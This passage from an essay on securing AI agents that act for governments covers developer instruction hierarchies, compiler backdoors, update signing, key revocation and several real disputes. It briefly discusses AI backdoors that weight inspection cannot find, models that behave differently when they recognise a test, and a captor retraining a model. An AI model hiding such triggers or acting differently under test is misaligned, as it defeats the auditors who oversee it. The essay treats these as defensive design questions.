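Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing whose instructions their models should follow, and each places itself at the top.

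Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build services on Claude, and the users of those services. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order is not strict. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic attributes this priority to its responsibility for Claude under current laws and norms, not to any special wisdom. Claude may refuse even Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical, and should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company.

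OpenAI's Model Spec ranked instructions more formally in its late 2025 version. The highest level, "root", held rules from OpenAI that no one else could override. System-level rules ranked next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

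Neither company gives a minister's signature a rank of its own. Under Anthropic's scheme, a ministry that deploys the agent is an operator, and an order with five valid signatures is still an operator's instruction. A state that wants its signed orders to rank higher would have to negotiate this with the developer, which would then train the agent accordingly.

Anthropic also says what Claude should do if Anthropic's own authority is compromised. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

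Under this rule, many captures would make the system stop instead of obeying the captor, which is usually the less dangerous failure for a system that can fire weapons. One weakness is that a captor who controls training can train Claude not to follow the rule, because Claude is not supposed to resist retraining. Anthropic accepts this because training can go wrong, and a model that resisted correction whenever it judged its developers corrupt would be dangerous if it were wrong. Another weakness is that an attacker could block a ministry's genuine orders by fabricating convincing evidence of a theft.

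The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that buys a specialised model should ask the developer which rules it used in training and request the test results, since publishing a rule does not guarantee that the model follows it.

### Trusting Trust and the hidden compiler

A separate verifier with readable source code avoids many of these problems, but the code that people read is not what the machine runs. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source into an executable file. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could defeat any review of the source.

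Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version, and Thompson's attack exploits this in three steps.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
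3. The attacker compiles this source once, keeps the resulting executable and restores the original, clean source.

From then on, the executable compiler puts both changes back whenever somebody compiles the clean source. A reviewer could read every line of source code for the password program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. In the ministry's case, the target would be the verifier, and the hidden addition would be the exception for orders that contain t. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects against untrusted code. He noted that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in a processor's microcode.

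David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a countermeasure in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let s be the source of the suspect compiler, A its executable file and T the second compiler. Write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The tester computes:

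B₁ = T(s)

B₂ = B₁(s)

and then compares B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will differ from A because T translates the source in its own way. But if T compiles s faithfully, B₁ does exactly what s specifies. An untampered A does too, so both should produce identical files when they compile s. The tester first confirms that A reproduces itself, A(s) = A. A compiler with Thompson's trap would pass that test but fail the comparison with B₂, the file B₁ produces from s, because B₁ never contained the trap and could not insert it into B₂.

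The second compiler can have ordinary flaws, as long as it translates s correctly and does not contain a matching trap. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The method also needs compilers that always produce the same file from the same source, so the tester must remove variations such as embedded dates. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate trap, which the comparison exposed.

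A match shows only that A corresponds to s. Reviewers must still read s, then rebuild the verifier with the checked compiler and compare the result with the file in use. This is manageable for a verifier of a few thousand lines.

Nothing comparable exists for a large language model. Its developer has training data and code but no readable source that specifies what the weights should do. Repeating the training run would cost about as much as the original, and a mismatch would not prove tampering, because random choices and small variations in parallel arithmetic usually produce different weights each time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection of the weights can find certain hidden behaviour in some models. This is a strong reason to keep the signature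 check out of the weights.

### An audit procedure

The auditor should answer to someone other than the vendor, the developer and the office that runs the agent. An audit of the ministry's payment agent could go as follows.

1. Start from the bank transfer and work backwards, listing every component that could cause it. Then disconnect the verifier and have the agent attempt a small payment. If the money moves, the agent can bypass the check, and the remaining steps can wait until someone has fixed this.

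2. For each component, name everyone who wrote it, can change it or can choose which version runs. Include the system prompt, the model's weights, the compiler and the device's built-in software. Match every change in the past year to an approval, using logs that the people making the changes cannot edit.

3. Have two teams that did not write the verifier read its source separately. They should trace every path that ends in a release and confirm that each one passes through the signature check.

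4. Check the compiler by Wheeler's method, rebuild the verifier and compare it with the running copy. Some chips can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which is better evidence than a fingerprint from the software itself, though it adds the chip's maker to the list from the second step.

5. Replace the model with a program that attempts every action the tools allow, with missing, expired, revoked and altered signatures. The verifier should stop all the unauthorised ones, because its protection must not depend on a well-behaved model.

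6. Before each new model version goes into service, give it a large sample of genuine orders and count the refusals. If it carries out all n of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate for similar orders is below 3/n, so 3,000 orders support a bound of 0.1%. The bound does not cover a hidden trigger, or a model that recognises the test and behaves differently. The ministry should therefore keep the previous version ready to run.

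7. Record the fingerprint of the approved weights and prompt, and have the host's hardware refuse to load anything else. This guarantees that the ministry runs what it tested, though not that the tests found everything.

8. With the management's permission, ask one employee of the vendor, one of the model's developer and one of the host to try to change what the agent does, each working alone and in a copy of the system that cannot move real money. If any of them succeeds, that person is a minimal capturing group of one, and the ministry should not connect the agent to real accounts until the change needs a second person from a different organisation.

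## Controlling updates to the authorization rules

An audit covers the verifier that was running on the day of the audit, and the next update can replace it. Which orders pass depends on the verifier's trust anchors R, its rules P and its program V. In many systems one update key controls all three, because the verifier treats an update u much as it treats an order:

install u if Verify(pk_U, u, σ_U) = accept

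Here pk_U is the update signer's public key and σ_U is the signature on the update.

Suppose someone has captured that key and wants the finance ministry's agent to pay €50 million to a shell company. An update to R could add the captor's anchor, so that the captor can certify a finance official who does not exist. An update to P could raise a junior official's payment limit from €10,000 to €50 million, so that one bribed official's genuine signature is enough. An update to V could remove the check.

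If the captor changes R or P, every signature on the payment order is valid under the anchors and rules then in force, so an auditor who examined only the order would find nothing wrong. The captor could then restore the old settings with a second update. The verifier should therefore record a fingerprint of R, P and V beside every order it releases, in a log that the update signer cannot edit. Retraining the model is also an update and needs the same record.

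### *Apple v. FBI*

Vendors usually hold the update key, and a court can order a vendor to use it. After an attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it enforced delays between guesses. The FBI could not install software that lacked these protections, because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed.

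On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. According to EPIC's *Apple v. FBI*, a case summary from a privacy group that supported Apple, the company had to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically and remove the added delays. It could do so by supplying a signed software file that ran in the phone's memory and loaded only on that phone.

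Apple refused, calling the demand a threat to its customers' security in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). In court, the company argued that the Act did not let a judge force it to write such software, and that the order violated its rights to free speech and due process.

On 10 March, prosecutors argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that the order was modest. Apple had estimated that complying would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The prosecutors said the file would be useless on other phones, because Apple would tie it to one phone's identification number and any alteration would invalidate the signature. They had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key, which they called "the keys to the kingdom", but in a footnote they added that taking both might be an alternative if Apple preferred less work.

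Five days later, Apple (2016) objected in its last brief that the government's theory set no limit on what courts could order. If a court could order this "GovtOS", Apple argued, it could later order software that tracked a phone's location or listened through its microphone.

The prosecutors were probably right about the file, but that did not address Apple's worry about later orders. The same court could require a second file for another phone, and the only safeguard would be a judge's view of the facts. With a payment agent, an update tied to one machine would also be harder to detect, because no other customer would receive a copy.

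No appeals court settled the question. On 21 March the government reported that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, and a week later it had the data. Pym vacated her order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

The government had told the court that it needed Apple's help. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that this was an honest belief based on an incomplete search. When prosecutors applied for the order, one FBI unit had only just begun asking its vendors for help, and its chief knew that one vendor had almost finished a suitable method. The unit leading the search had not confirmed that anyone had consulted the first unit. A judge deciding whether a compelled update is necessary depends on the agency's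 own account of the alternatives.

A ministry cannot stop a court from giving orders to the ministry's vendor, but it can require every update to carry a second signature from an institution that the same order would not cover.

### The UK's secret notices to Apple

Apple could at least fight the American order in public. In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act lets the government secretly require a technology company to change its services to assist surveillance (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). Such an order is called a technical capability notice.

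The press reported in early 2025 that Apple had received a secret encryption notice from the British government. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud data on users' own devices, where Apple cannot use them. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), Apple appears to have done this to comply with the notice.

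In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand. Newspapers reported a new notice that September, and Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* relays a Financial Times report that it covers only UK users. Apple's first legal challenge lapsed after circumstances changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected the government's claim that even confirming a notice would damage national security, and its three judges stated that Apple had received one. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

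The government argues that such matters should be decided by elected ministers and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". It also says that it never has direct access to a company's systems. This is a fair argument in a democracy, but secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to plan. The tribunal quoted a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice-president but not Congress.

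The known dispute concerns access to stored data, and there is no public evidence that Britain has used a notice to change how a system authorises orders. But a vendor that received a notice like Apple's might never tell the ministry it supplies. The ministry therefore needs a way to detect unexpected updates without relying on the vendor to disclose them.

### The WordPress plugin takeover

Sometimes the operator of the update service changes the software on its own initiative. WordPress is a program for running websites, and most sites that use it fetch updates from WordPress.org. Matt Mullenweg controls that service and heads Automattic, which competes with the hosting firm WP Engine. In September 2024, during a trademark dispute between the two firms, Mullenweg barred WP Engine from WordPress.org.

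WP Engine made Advanced Custom Fields (ACF), which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did Automattic commit open source theft?* ranks as the 28th most popular WordPress add-on. Its public listing showed more than two million active installations. In October 2024, *Secure Custom Fields* announced that WordPress.org had made its own version of ACF under a new name, removing the advertisements for WP Engine's paid edition and fixing a security problem. The new version took over ACF's listing, so sites with automatic updates switched to it without their owners doing anything.

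The number of sites that switched is uncertain. WP Engine had moved its own customers to a separate update service on 1 October, so they kept the original. Sites that had followed the ACF team's instructions to fetch updates from the maker also kept it.

The blog post *WordPress.org’s latest move involves taking control of a WP Engine plugin* pointed out that WP Engine had already fixed a security flaw in ACF, but the ban kept it from delivering the fix through WordPress.org. Users needed the fix, but Mullenweg had helped create the emergency that WordPress.org then gave as a reason for replacing the software.

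In December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* granted WP Engine's request with modifications. Engadget's *WP Engine wins preliminary injunction in WordPress legal battle* reports that Automattic had to restore WP Engine's control of ACF. The ruling was provisional, pending a trial. WP Tavern's *Court Grants WP Engine Preliminary Injunction Against Automattic* reports that the ruling did not mention the replacement plugin.

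The court took about two months to act. In that time, a captured payment agent could have emptied the ministry's accounts. The sites that avoided the replacement already had another source of updates. A ministry should arrange one in advance, with its own signing keys, and practise switching to it.

### How The Update Framework divides the power to update

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification, begun in 2009, for limiting the damage that any one stolen key or malicious server can do to an update system. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signature threshold. A verifier counts each key only once towards a threshold.

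| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be | What its holders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds for all four roles | Offline | Replace everyone else |
| Targets | Fingerprints and sizes of the approved files | Offline | Approve a malicious file |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists of approved files | Offline | Help combine lists from different dates |
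| Timestamp | Fingerprint of the latest snapshot | Online, for frequent automatic signing | Hide new releases for a time |

A verifier looks for an update in this order:

1. It fetches any newer root file and learns which keys to trust for the other roles.
2. It fetches the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot.
3. It fetches the snapshot, which identifies the current list of approved files.
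4. It fetches that list, then downloads the update and compares its size and fingerprint with the entry.

The verifier also checks version numbers and expiry dates. The version check prevents rollback attacks, in which someone supplies an old release that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. The verifier stores the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

Expiry dates expose a freeze attack, in which someone who controls the network keeps sending the same old files so that a fix never arrives. The verifier detects the problem when those files expire, but TUF leaves the response to the system's designer. If the ministry's verifier then stops processing orders, anyone who can block its connection can halt all payments. If it continues, it may be running a program that attackers know how to defeat. A reasonable compromise is to raise an alarm, hold large orders and let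 small ones through for a few more days.

The division helps only if different people hold the keys and the thresholds are high enough. *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, a manual page for one commercial system built on TUF, gives a default root threshold of one signature. A ministry that bought such a system and kept that default would have a minimal capturing group of one.

TUF also checks only who approved a file. An update would pass every check even if a court had compelled the authorised signers to approve it, or if they had abused their position, as Mullenweg's critics say he did.

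### Replacing two of five root holders

To change the root holders, TUF requires enough signatures from the old set and enough from the new one. Suppose version 7 of the root file lists Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva, with a threshold of three. Dev and Eva retire, and Femi and Gita take their places. Version 8 therefore lists Ana, Ben, Carla, Femi and Gita, again with a threshold of three. A verifier that holds version 7 accepts version 8 if it has:

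at least 3 signatures from {Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Eva}, and

at least 3 signatures from {Ana, Ben, Carla, Femi, Gita}

Ana, Ben and Carla belong to both sets, so their three signatures are enough. If Carla is ill, four signatures are needed: Ana's, Ben's, one retiring holder's and one new holder's. If she is ill and both retiring holders have lost their keys, the change must wait until she recovers. The ministry should therefore replace holders while the old ones can still sign.

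The signatures from the new set show that enough of its members have working keys, which prevents an accidental lockout, but they don't protect against a captor who controls three of the old keys. The captor could satisfy both conditions with a version 8 listing five new keys of their own. They could also lower the threshold to one. TUF's specification warns that safe recovery after the loss of a threshold of root keys is nearly impossible, and recommends delivering new keys by some other route. The ministry could set the root threshold at four of five and let any three release holders approve ordinary updates, though two root holders could then block a change of keys.

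Retired keys remain dangerous too. A verifier that has been in a storeroom since version 7 still trusts Dev's and Eva's keys, even if version 7 has expired, because TUF ignores that expiry date while the verifier catches up. Someone with those two keys and one other could give it a false version 8, so Dev and Eva should destroy their keys once every device has confirmed the change. The verifier must go through every version in order, so the ministry has to keep all the old root files available.

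Operators tend to postpone root key changes. Microsoft planned to change the root key in its update service for connected devices in August 2025, but postponed the change after customers described the impact. The managers of the internet's domain name system also delayed a root key change by a year.

### Release logs and reproducible builds

A release log makes it hard for a vendor to secretly give one customer a different version. It works like Certificate Transparency, with programs in place of certificates. The vendor publishes a fingerprint of each release in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the verifier installs only updates that come with proof that they are in the log. A special file for one machine, like the one the FBI wanted, would either appear in the log or fail to install. The entry is only a fingerprint, so somebody must watch the log for releases that the vendor has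 not announced or explained.

The verifier also needs the log's public key, and the update system may supply it. Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer's implementation of The Update Framework* describes a product that uses the framework (TUF) to distribute the keys of four services, including Rekor, a log of software signatures. In a design like this, whoever captures the TUF root can replace the log's key and produce false proofs of publication. A ministry could have a separate group approve any change to that key.

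A log entry does not show what the program does. Reviewers can read the source code and rebuild the program from it, as in an audit, but only if the vendor provides a reproducible build, meaning one that gives the same file every time. If the vendor also publishes the exact tools it used, anyone can build a copy and compare fingerprints:

H(Build(s, e)) = H(r)

Here s is the source, e is the set of tools, r is the vendor's release and H is the fingerprint function.

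In 2020, intruders inserted a back door into a release from the American software company SolarWinds while the company's computers were building it. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Independent builders working from the clean source would have obtained a different fingerprint from the signed release's.

The ministry could name three builders in separate institutions and have the verifier require matching results from two. If the source code contains a back door, all three will reproduce it, so someone must still read every change. Rebuilding does not work for a model's weights, but the ministry can still use a log to confirm that it received the same weights as the developer's other customers.

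### Who would sign changes to AI chips

Several papers in 2025 proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would put rules about permitted computations into AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes modules, which it calls conceptual, that enclose each powerful chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that watches the chip's instructions and data.

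States would agree on the rules and sign any changes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring signatures from some key states or from a large majority of participants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would require signatures for changes to both the rules and the chip's built-in software, with a threshold ranging from a large fraction of participants to all of them.

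The choice of who must sign matters most when the chips have a flaw. If all twenty states must sign, any one of them can block the repair, perhaps because it is exploiting the flaw. If any fifteen of the twenty can approve an update, it takes six to block a repair and fifteen to weaken the rules. If three named powers must sign, each has a veto. If their signatures are also sufficient, smaller states have no protection when the three agree.

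*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows different approvers for different kinds of update, and allows an update to change the rules for accepting later ones. Changing those rules should require the highest approval threshold in the system. Otherwise, a group that can approve minor repairs could use one to give itself power over everything else.

The signers' power has limits even if the chips work as intended. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a state able to make chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. The proposals also concern what a chip may compute, not whose orders an AI should follow. A ministry could run its verifier on such a chip, but it would want domestic signers for its own rules and would have to check that the foreign signers of the chip's software could not override them.

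### When a flaw needs fixing quickly

Every additional signature, rebuild and waiting period delays repairs as well as attacks. Microsoft issued a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Rushing updates is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though it withdrew the update within 78 minutes.

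A rough calculation shows how long a review can reasonably last. Suppose that the verifier has one serious flaw a year, and that each day without a repair carries a 1% chance that someone exploits it. A review lasting d days then adds a yearly risk of:

1 − 0.99^d

A ten-day review adds a 9.6% risk, and a two-day review adds 2.0%. If a single vendor has a 5% yearly chance of capture and the review would catch every malicious update, it reduces the total risk only if it takes less than about five days. If the ministry has split the update key among five independent holders, the risk of capture is 0.12%, and a delay of more than about three hours adds more risk than it removes. A shared boss or a single court with power over all five would make a longer review worthwhile again. The rates are invented, but they show that a ministry with well-separated signers has less reason to delay updates.

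The ministry can also give urgent updates less power. Let A be the set of orders that the verifier now accepts. An emergency rule may only add a set D of orders to reject:

A′ = A \ D, so A′ ⊆ A

Such a rule cannot add an anchor, raise a limit or make a forged order pass, so it could be safe to let any two of the five holders sign it. Those two could still use it to block genuine orders, so it should expire after three days, and renewing it should require three signatures.

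A new rejection rule cannot fix every flaw. If the mistake is in the code that reads an order before any rule applies, the ministry may have to stop the agent and make payments by hand until the full repair is ready. If the signature algorithm fails, the verifier needs new keys and a new way of checking signatures. The ministry should arrange for both to be reviewed, logged and installed in advance but left inactive, so that in an emergency the holders vote only on whether to switch.

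Fast repairs are also safer if the ministry buys three verifiers from unrelated vendors and the bank requires signatures from any two. The ministry can then install an urgent update on one verifier at once and review it afterwards, because a single bad verifier can neither release a payment nor block one. This does not help with a flaw in a code library that all three vendors use, because the ministry must not install unreviewed updates on two verifiers at the same time.

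## Setting the rules for revoking keys

Repairing the verifier does not help if someone has stolen a valid key. The ministry must cancel that key quickly, but an office that can cancel a stolen key can usually also cancel one that its rightful holder still controls.

### Lists, online checks and short lifetimes

A CA can tell verifiers which certificates it has revoked by publishing a revocation list, a signed and dated file with the serial number of every unexpired certificate it has revoked. Each verifier downloads the list regularly and rejects any certificate on it. Alternatively, the CA can run an online status service, which answers a verifier's query about a single certificate with a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's service replied "good" about serial numbers that DigiNotar had never issued. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules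 that CAs and browser makers have agreed for web certificates, now forbid most CAs from doing this.

Online checks also reveal who is using a certificate and when. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, closed its status service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because the CA could see which website each visitor was opening, and a government could compel it to keep records. The danger is greater for a state AI, because a revocation office would receive a query about the legislature's certificate as soon as the legislature's order arrived, and could reply "revoked" before the AI acted. A verifier can avoid alerting the office in this way by downloading revocation lists in advance.

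The CA can also issue certificates that expire within days, so that revocation hardly matters. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, a vote in August 2023 allowed such certificates on the web, made revocation lists compulsory and made status services optional. These short-lived certificates could at first last up to ten days, later reduced to seven, and CAs need not offer revocation for them.

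### When no revocation data arrives

When the verifier cannot get a fresh list or a reply, it can accept the order anyway (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Browsers have generally failed open, because otherwise a fault at one CA would make thousands of websites unreachable.

Failing open helps a thief who has a stolen key and can interfere with the verifier's connection. Even if the ministry revokes the key within minutes, the thief can keep the revocation from reaching the verifier. Failing closed helps a saboteur, who needs no key and can stop every order by cutting the connection, as with expired update files. It also lets the revocation office quietly stop the whole system by no longer publishing lists.

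Most designs fall somewhere between these extremes by setting a maximum age, s, for the list. If the latest list has the date t_L, the verifier accepts an order at time t only if:

t − t_L ≤ s

If s is twelve hours, a thief who blocks new lists can use a revoked key for up to twelve hours, and a saboteur who blocks them can stop all orders within the same time. Lowering s helps against the thief but also helps the saboteur. AULA has the same problem with drones that lose their radio link. Blycha and colleagues explain that a system that has not received a revocation keeps relying on the credential until its validity limits expire. Short limits let an enemy ground the drone by jamming the link, while long limits may let a dismissed commander's approval keep working.

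A ministry can make the saboteur's task harder without raising s. Because the lists are signed, anyone can pass on copies, so the verifier can fetch them from several unrelated servers. This does not help if the revocation office stops signing, so a second institution could have the power to extend the latest list's validity by two days, but not to add or remove names. A thief who wanted to hide a revocation for longer than s would then have to capture that institution as well as block the connection.

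The verifier can also treat different orders differently. When its revocation data is out of date, it should refuse an order to make a payment or carry out an attack, because a forged order could do permanent harm, but it should usually accept an order to stop.

### A stand-down order from a suspended key

Suppose a state AI flies patrol drones over the capital under an emergency decree, and the law lets the legislature end the deployment. The legislature is due to vote at noon on Monday. At eleven, the executive's revocation office suspends the legislature's key, announcing that someone may have stolen it. The vote passes and the speaker signs the stand-down order. Nobody outside the office can yet tell whether the key was really stolen.

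Suspension is temporary, while revocation is normally permanent. The rules for web certificates ban suspension, but many state identity systems allow it because people often misplace a card and then find it. The outcome at noon depends on who can suspend a key and what a suspended key can still do.

**One office can suspend a key at once.** If the verifier fetches a new list every ten minutes, it receives the suspension by 11:10. It rejects the noon order, and the drones keep flying. The legislature can sue, but a ruling in its favour does not affect the drones until the revocation office lifts the suspension or the verifier accepts the court's own signature.

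Much then depends on what happens to a suspended key if nobody acts. Multicert's *Certificate suspension* describes a Portuguese CA's rule that a suspended certificate becomes active again after three business days unless someone requests revocation. In Ukraine, according to Diia's *Status of a qualified certificate*, a suspension lasts up to 30 days, after which the provider revokes the certificate automatically. The Portuguese rule would give the legislature its key back on Thursday if nobody acted. Under the Ukrainian rule, the executive could get the key revoked by ignoring the legislature's application for 30 days.

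**Two of three branches must agree.** The verifier rejects the executive's request because neither the courts nor the legislature has signed it. The noon order passes and the drones land. To block the order, the executive would have needed the courts' key holder to sign, so the rule depends on that person's independence. If the legislature's key were really stolen, the legislature would need to get a second branch's signature in the middle of the night, so it should be able to suspend its own key alone, using a separate key stored elsewhere.

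**Suspension takes effect after 72 hours.** The suspension would begin at eleven on Thursday, so Monday's order would pass. But legislatures usually announce votes in advance, so the executive could have filed its request at eleven on Friday, and the key would have stopped working an hour before the vote. The delay protects the legislature only if a court can cancel a pending suspension within those three days.

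**A stand-down order stays valid while the suspension is contested.** The office can still suspend the key at once, and the verifier then rejects every order signed with it except a stand-down order, so the drones still land at noon. If a thief really has the key, the thief can only use it to ground the drones.

| Rule | Noon order | Who can block it | What a thief with the key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
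| Immediate suspension by one office | Rejected | The revocation office | Nothing, once the verifier has the new list |
| Suspension by two of three branches | Accepted | The executive and the courts together | Give any order until two branches act |
| Suspension after 72 hours | Accepted | Anyone who can file three days before the vote | Give any order for three more days |
| Stand-down order survives | Accepted | The executive and the courts together | Stop the AI, but not command it |

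The last rule handles this case best, but the designer must write it carefully. Like an emergency update rule, a stand-down order should only be able to narrow what the AI may do. Every suspension should count as contested until a court confirms it, because a rule that requires the legislature to file an objection could fail if the executive also controls the filing system.

The executive must also be unable to restart the drones alone. Otherwise, it could reverse a stand-down order minutes after it took effect. Restarting should need the legislature's signature or a court's. A thief who stole a key could then keep the drones grounded until a court ruled. That delay may be tolerable for patrols, but not for air defence or pension payments. For those systems, the law should specify a reduced service that continues after a stand-down.

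Revocation rules can also take into account when an order was signed. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* notes that legally binding digital signatures in Estonia have always carried a time-stamp, so people can prove they signed before a problem became known. In the drone case, the speaker could sign the stand-down order before the debate, obtain an independent time-stamp and release the order only if the vote passed. A verifier that checked the key's status at the time of signing would accept the order even if the key had since been revoked. The speaker could abuse this by releasing the order without a vote, so the clerk who records votes should have to sign as well.

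All of this assumes that the verifier follows the chosen rule, and whether it does depends on who controls its updates. Giving the legislature a separate root would remove the executive's office from the decision but would create other problems.

### Refusing to renew

The executive may not need to suspend anything. If the legislature's certificate expires soon, the CA can simply decline to issue another one.

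This power has grown on the web as certificate lifetimes have shortened. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a schedule for cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs voted for it, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. The ballot argued that revocation often fails because it depends on several parties acting correctly, while verifiers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The current rules include the schedule, and the 200-day limit is already in force.

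When a certificate with lifetime L comes up for renewal, the time that remains depends on how early its holder asks. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, described renewal after two-thirds of the lifetime as fairly common. A holder who follows this practice and meets a refusal has a working key for another:

L − (2/3)L = L/3

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Renewals per year | Time left after a refusal |
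|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1.4 | 133 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2.7 | 67 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 5.5 | 33 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 12 | 16 days |
| Short-lived certificate | 7 days | 78 | 2 days |

These limits apply to website certificates, and a state can set different limits for its officials' certificates, but the same arithmetic applies to both. WP Engine waited about two months for a court to restore its control of a WordPress plugin. A legislature with a 200-day certificate could just about wait that long, but one with a 47-day certificate would lose its key six weeks before the ruling.

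A refusal to renew a certificate is harder to notice than a revocation. It doesn't appear on any revocation list, and the CA can describe it as a delay in checking documents. Sanctions can also block renewal if the CA is abroad. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but they make every office more dependent on the CA's continued cooperation.

A backup CA with limited powers could reduce this dependence. It could extend an existing certificate for the same office and public key, as long as nobody had validly revoked it, but could not certify a new key. Both CAs would then have to refuse in order to block a renewal, and someone who captured the backup could not use it to create a false official.

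Expiry can also work in the legislature's favour. Suppose the drones' mandate lasts 30 days and only the legislature can renew it. The executive would then gain nothing by suspending the legislature's key, because the drones would have to land when the mandate ran out. Anyone who could prevent the legislature from meeting or signing could also ground the drones, so this arrangement suits emergency powers better than services that people need every day.

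### Estonia's suspension of 760,000 identity cards

Estonia has shown how much power a state can exercise by suspending keys, in a case where it had good reason to do so. Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to public and private services. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the cards' chips, which the German company Infineon made. The chips generated weak RSA keys, so an attacker with enough computing power could calculate a card's private key from its public key. The flaw affected most cards issued since October 2014.

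The police board, which issues the cards, did not suspend them immediately. Valtna-Dvořák (2020) explains in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* that an immediate block would have disrupted health services, tax services and the government's own exchange of documents. The newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna reported that the board did not consider a theoretical risk sufficient grounds for revoking every certificate, but would consider one cracked card sufficient. Estonia closed its public database of card keys to make it harder for attackers to obtain a key to work on. Meanwhile, engineers prepared a software update that replaced the RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys.

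RIA released the update on 25 October, and the researchers' full findings were due five days later. On 2 November, the cabinet endorsed a proposal from the police board and RIA to block the affected certificates at midnight the next day. ID.ee (2017) published the government's reasons. Nobody knew of any identity theft, but officials now considered the threat real, partly because the flaw affected cards and computers worldwide and had attracted criminal networks. The head of the police board issued the suspension, which covered about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

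The government suspended the certificates instead of revoking them, so people could restore a card by updating it at home or at a police office. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), about 330,000 people had updated their cards by 8 December. The rest had until the end of March 2018, after which the police board would revoke their certificates permanently. The cards remained valid for travel, and people could still sign with a separate mobile phone system. RIA later reported in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* that it knew of no misuse of the flaw.

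The suspension was probably the right decision. It removed a serious risk with moderate disruption, and the update let people use their cards again. But it took only a cabinet meeting and one official's decision to stop more than half the population from using the cards for electronic signatures. On average, Estonians cast about 30% of their votes online, so a government that invented a similar emergency just before an election could stop many people from voting online.

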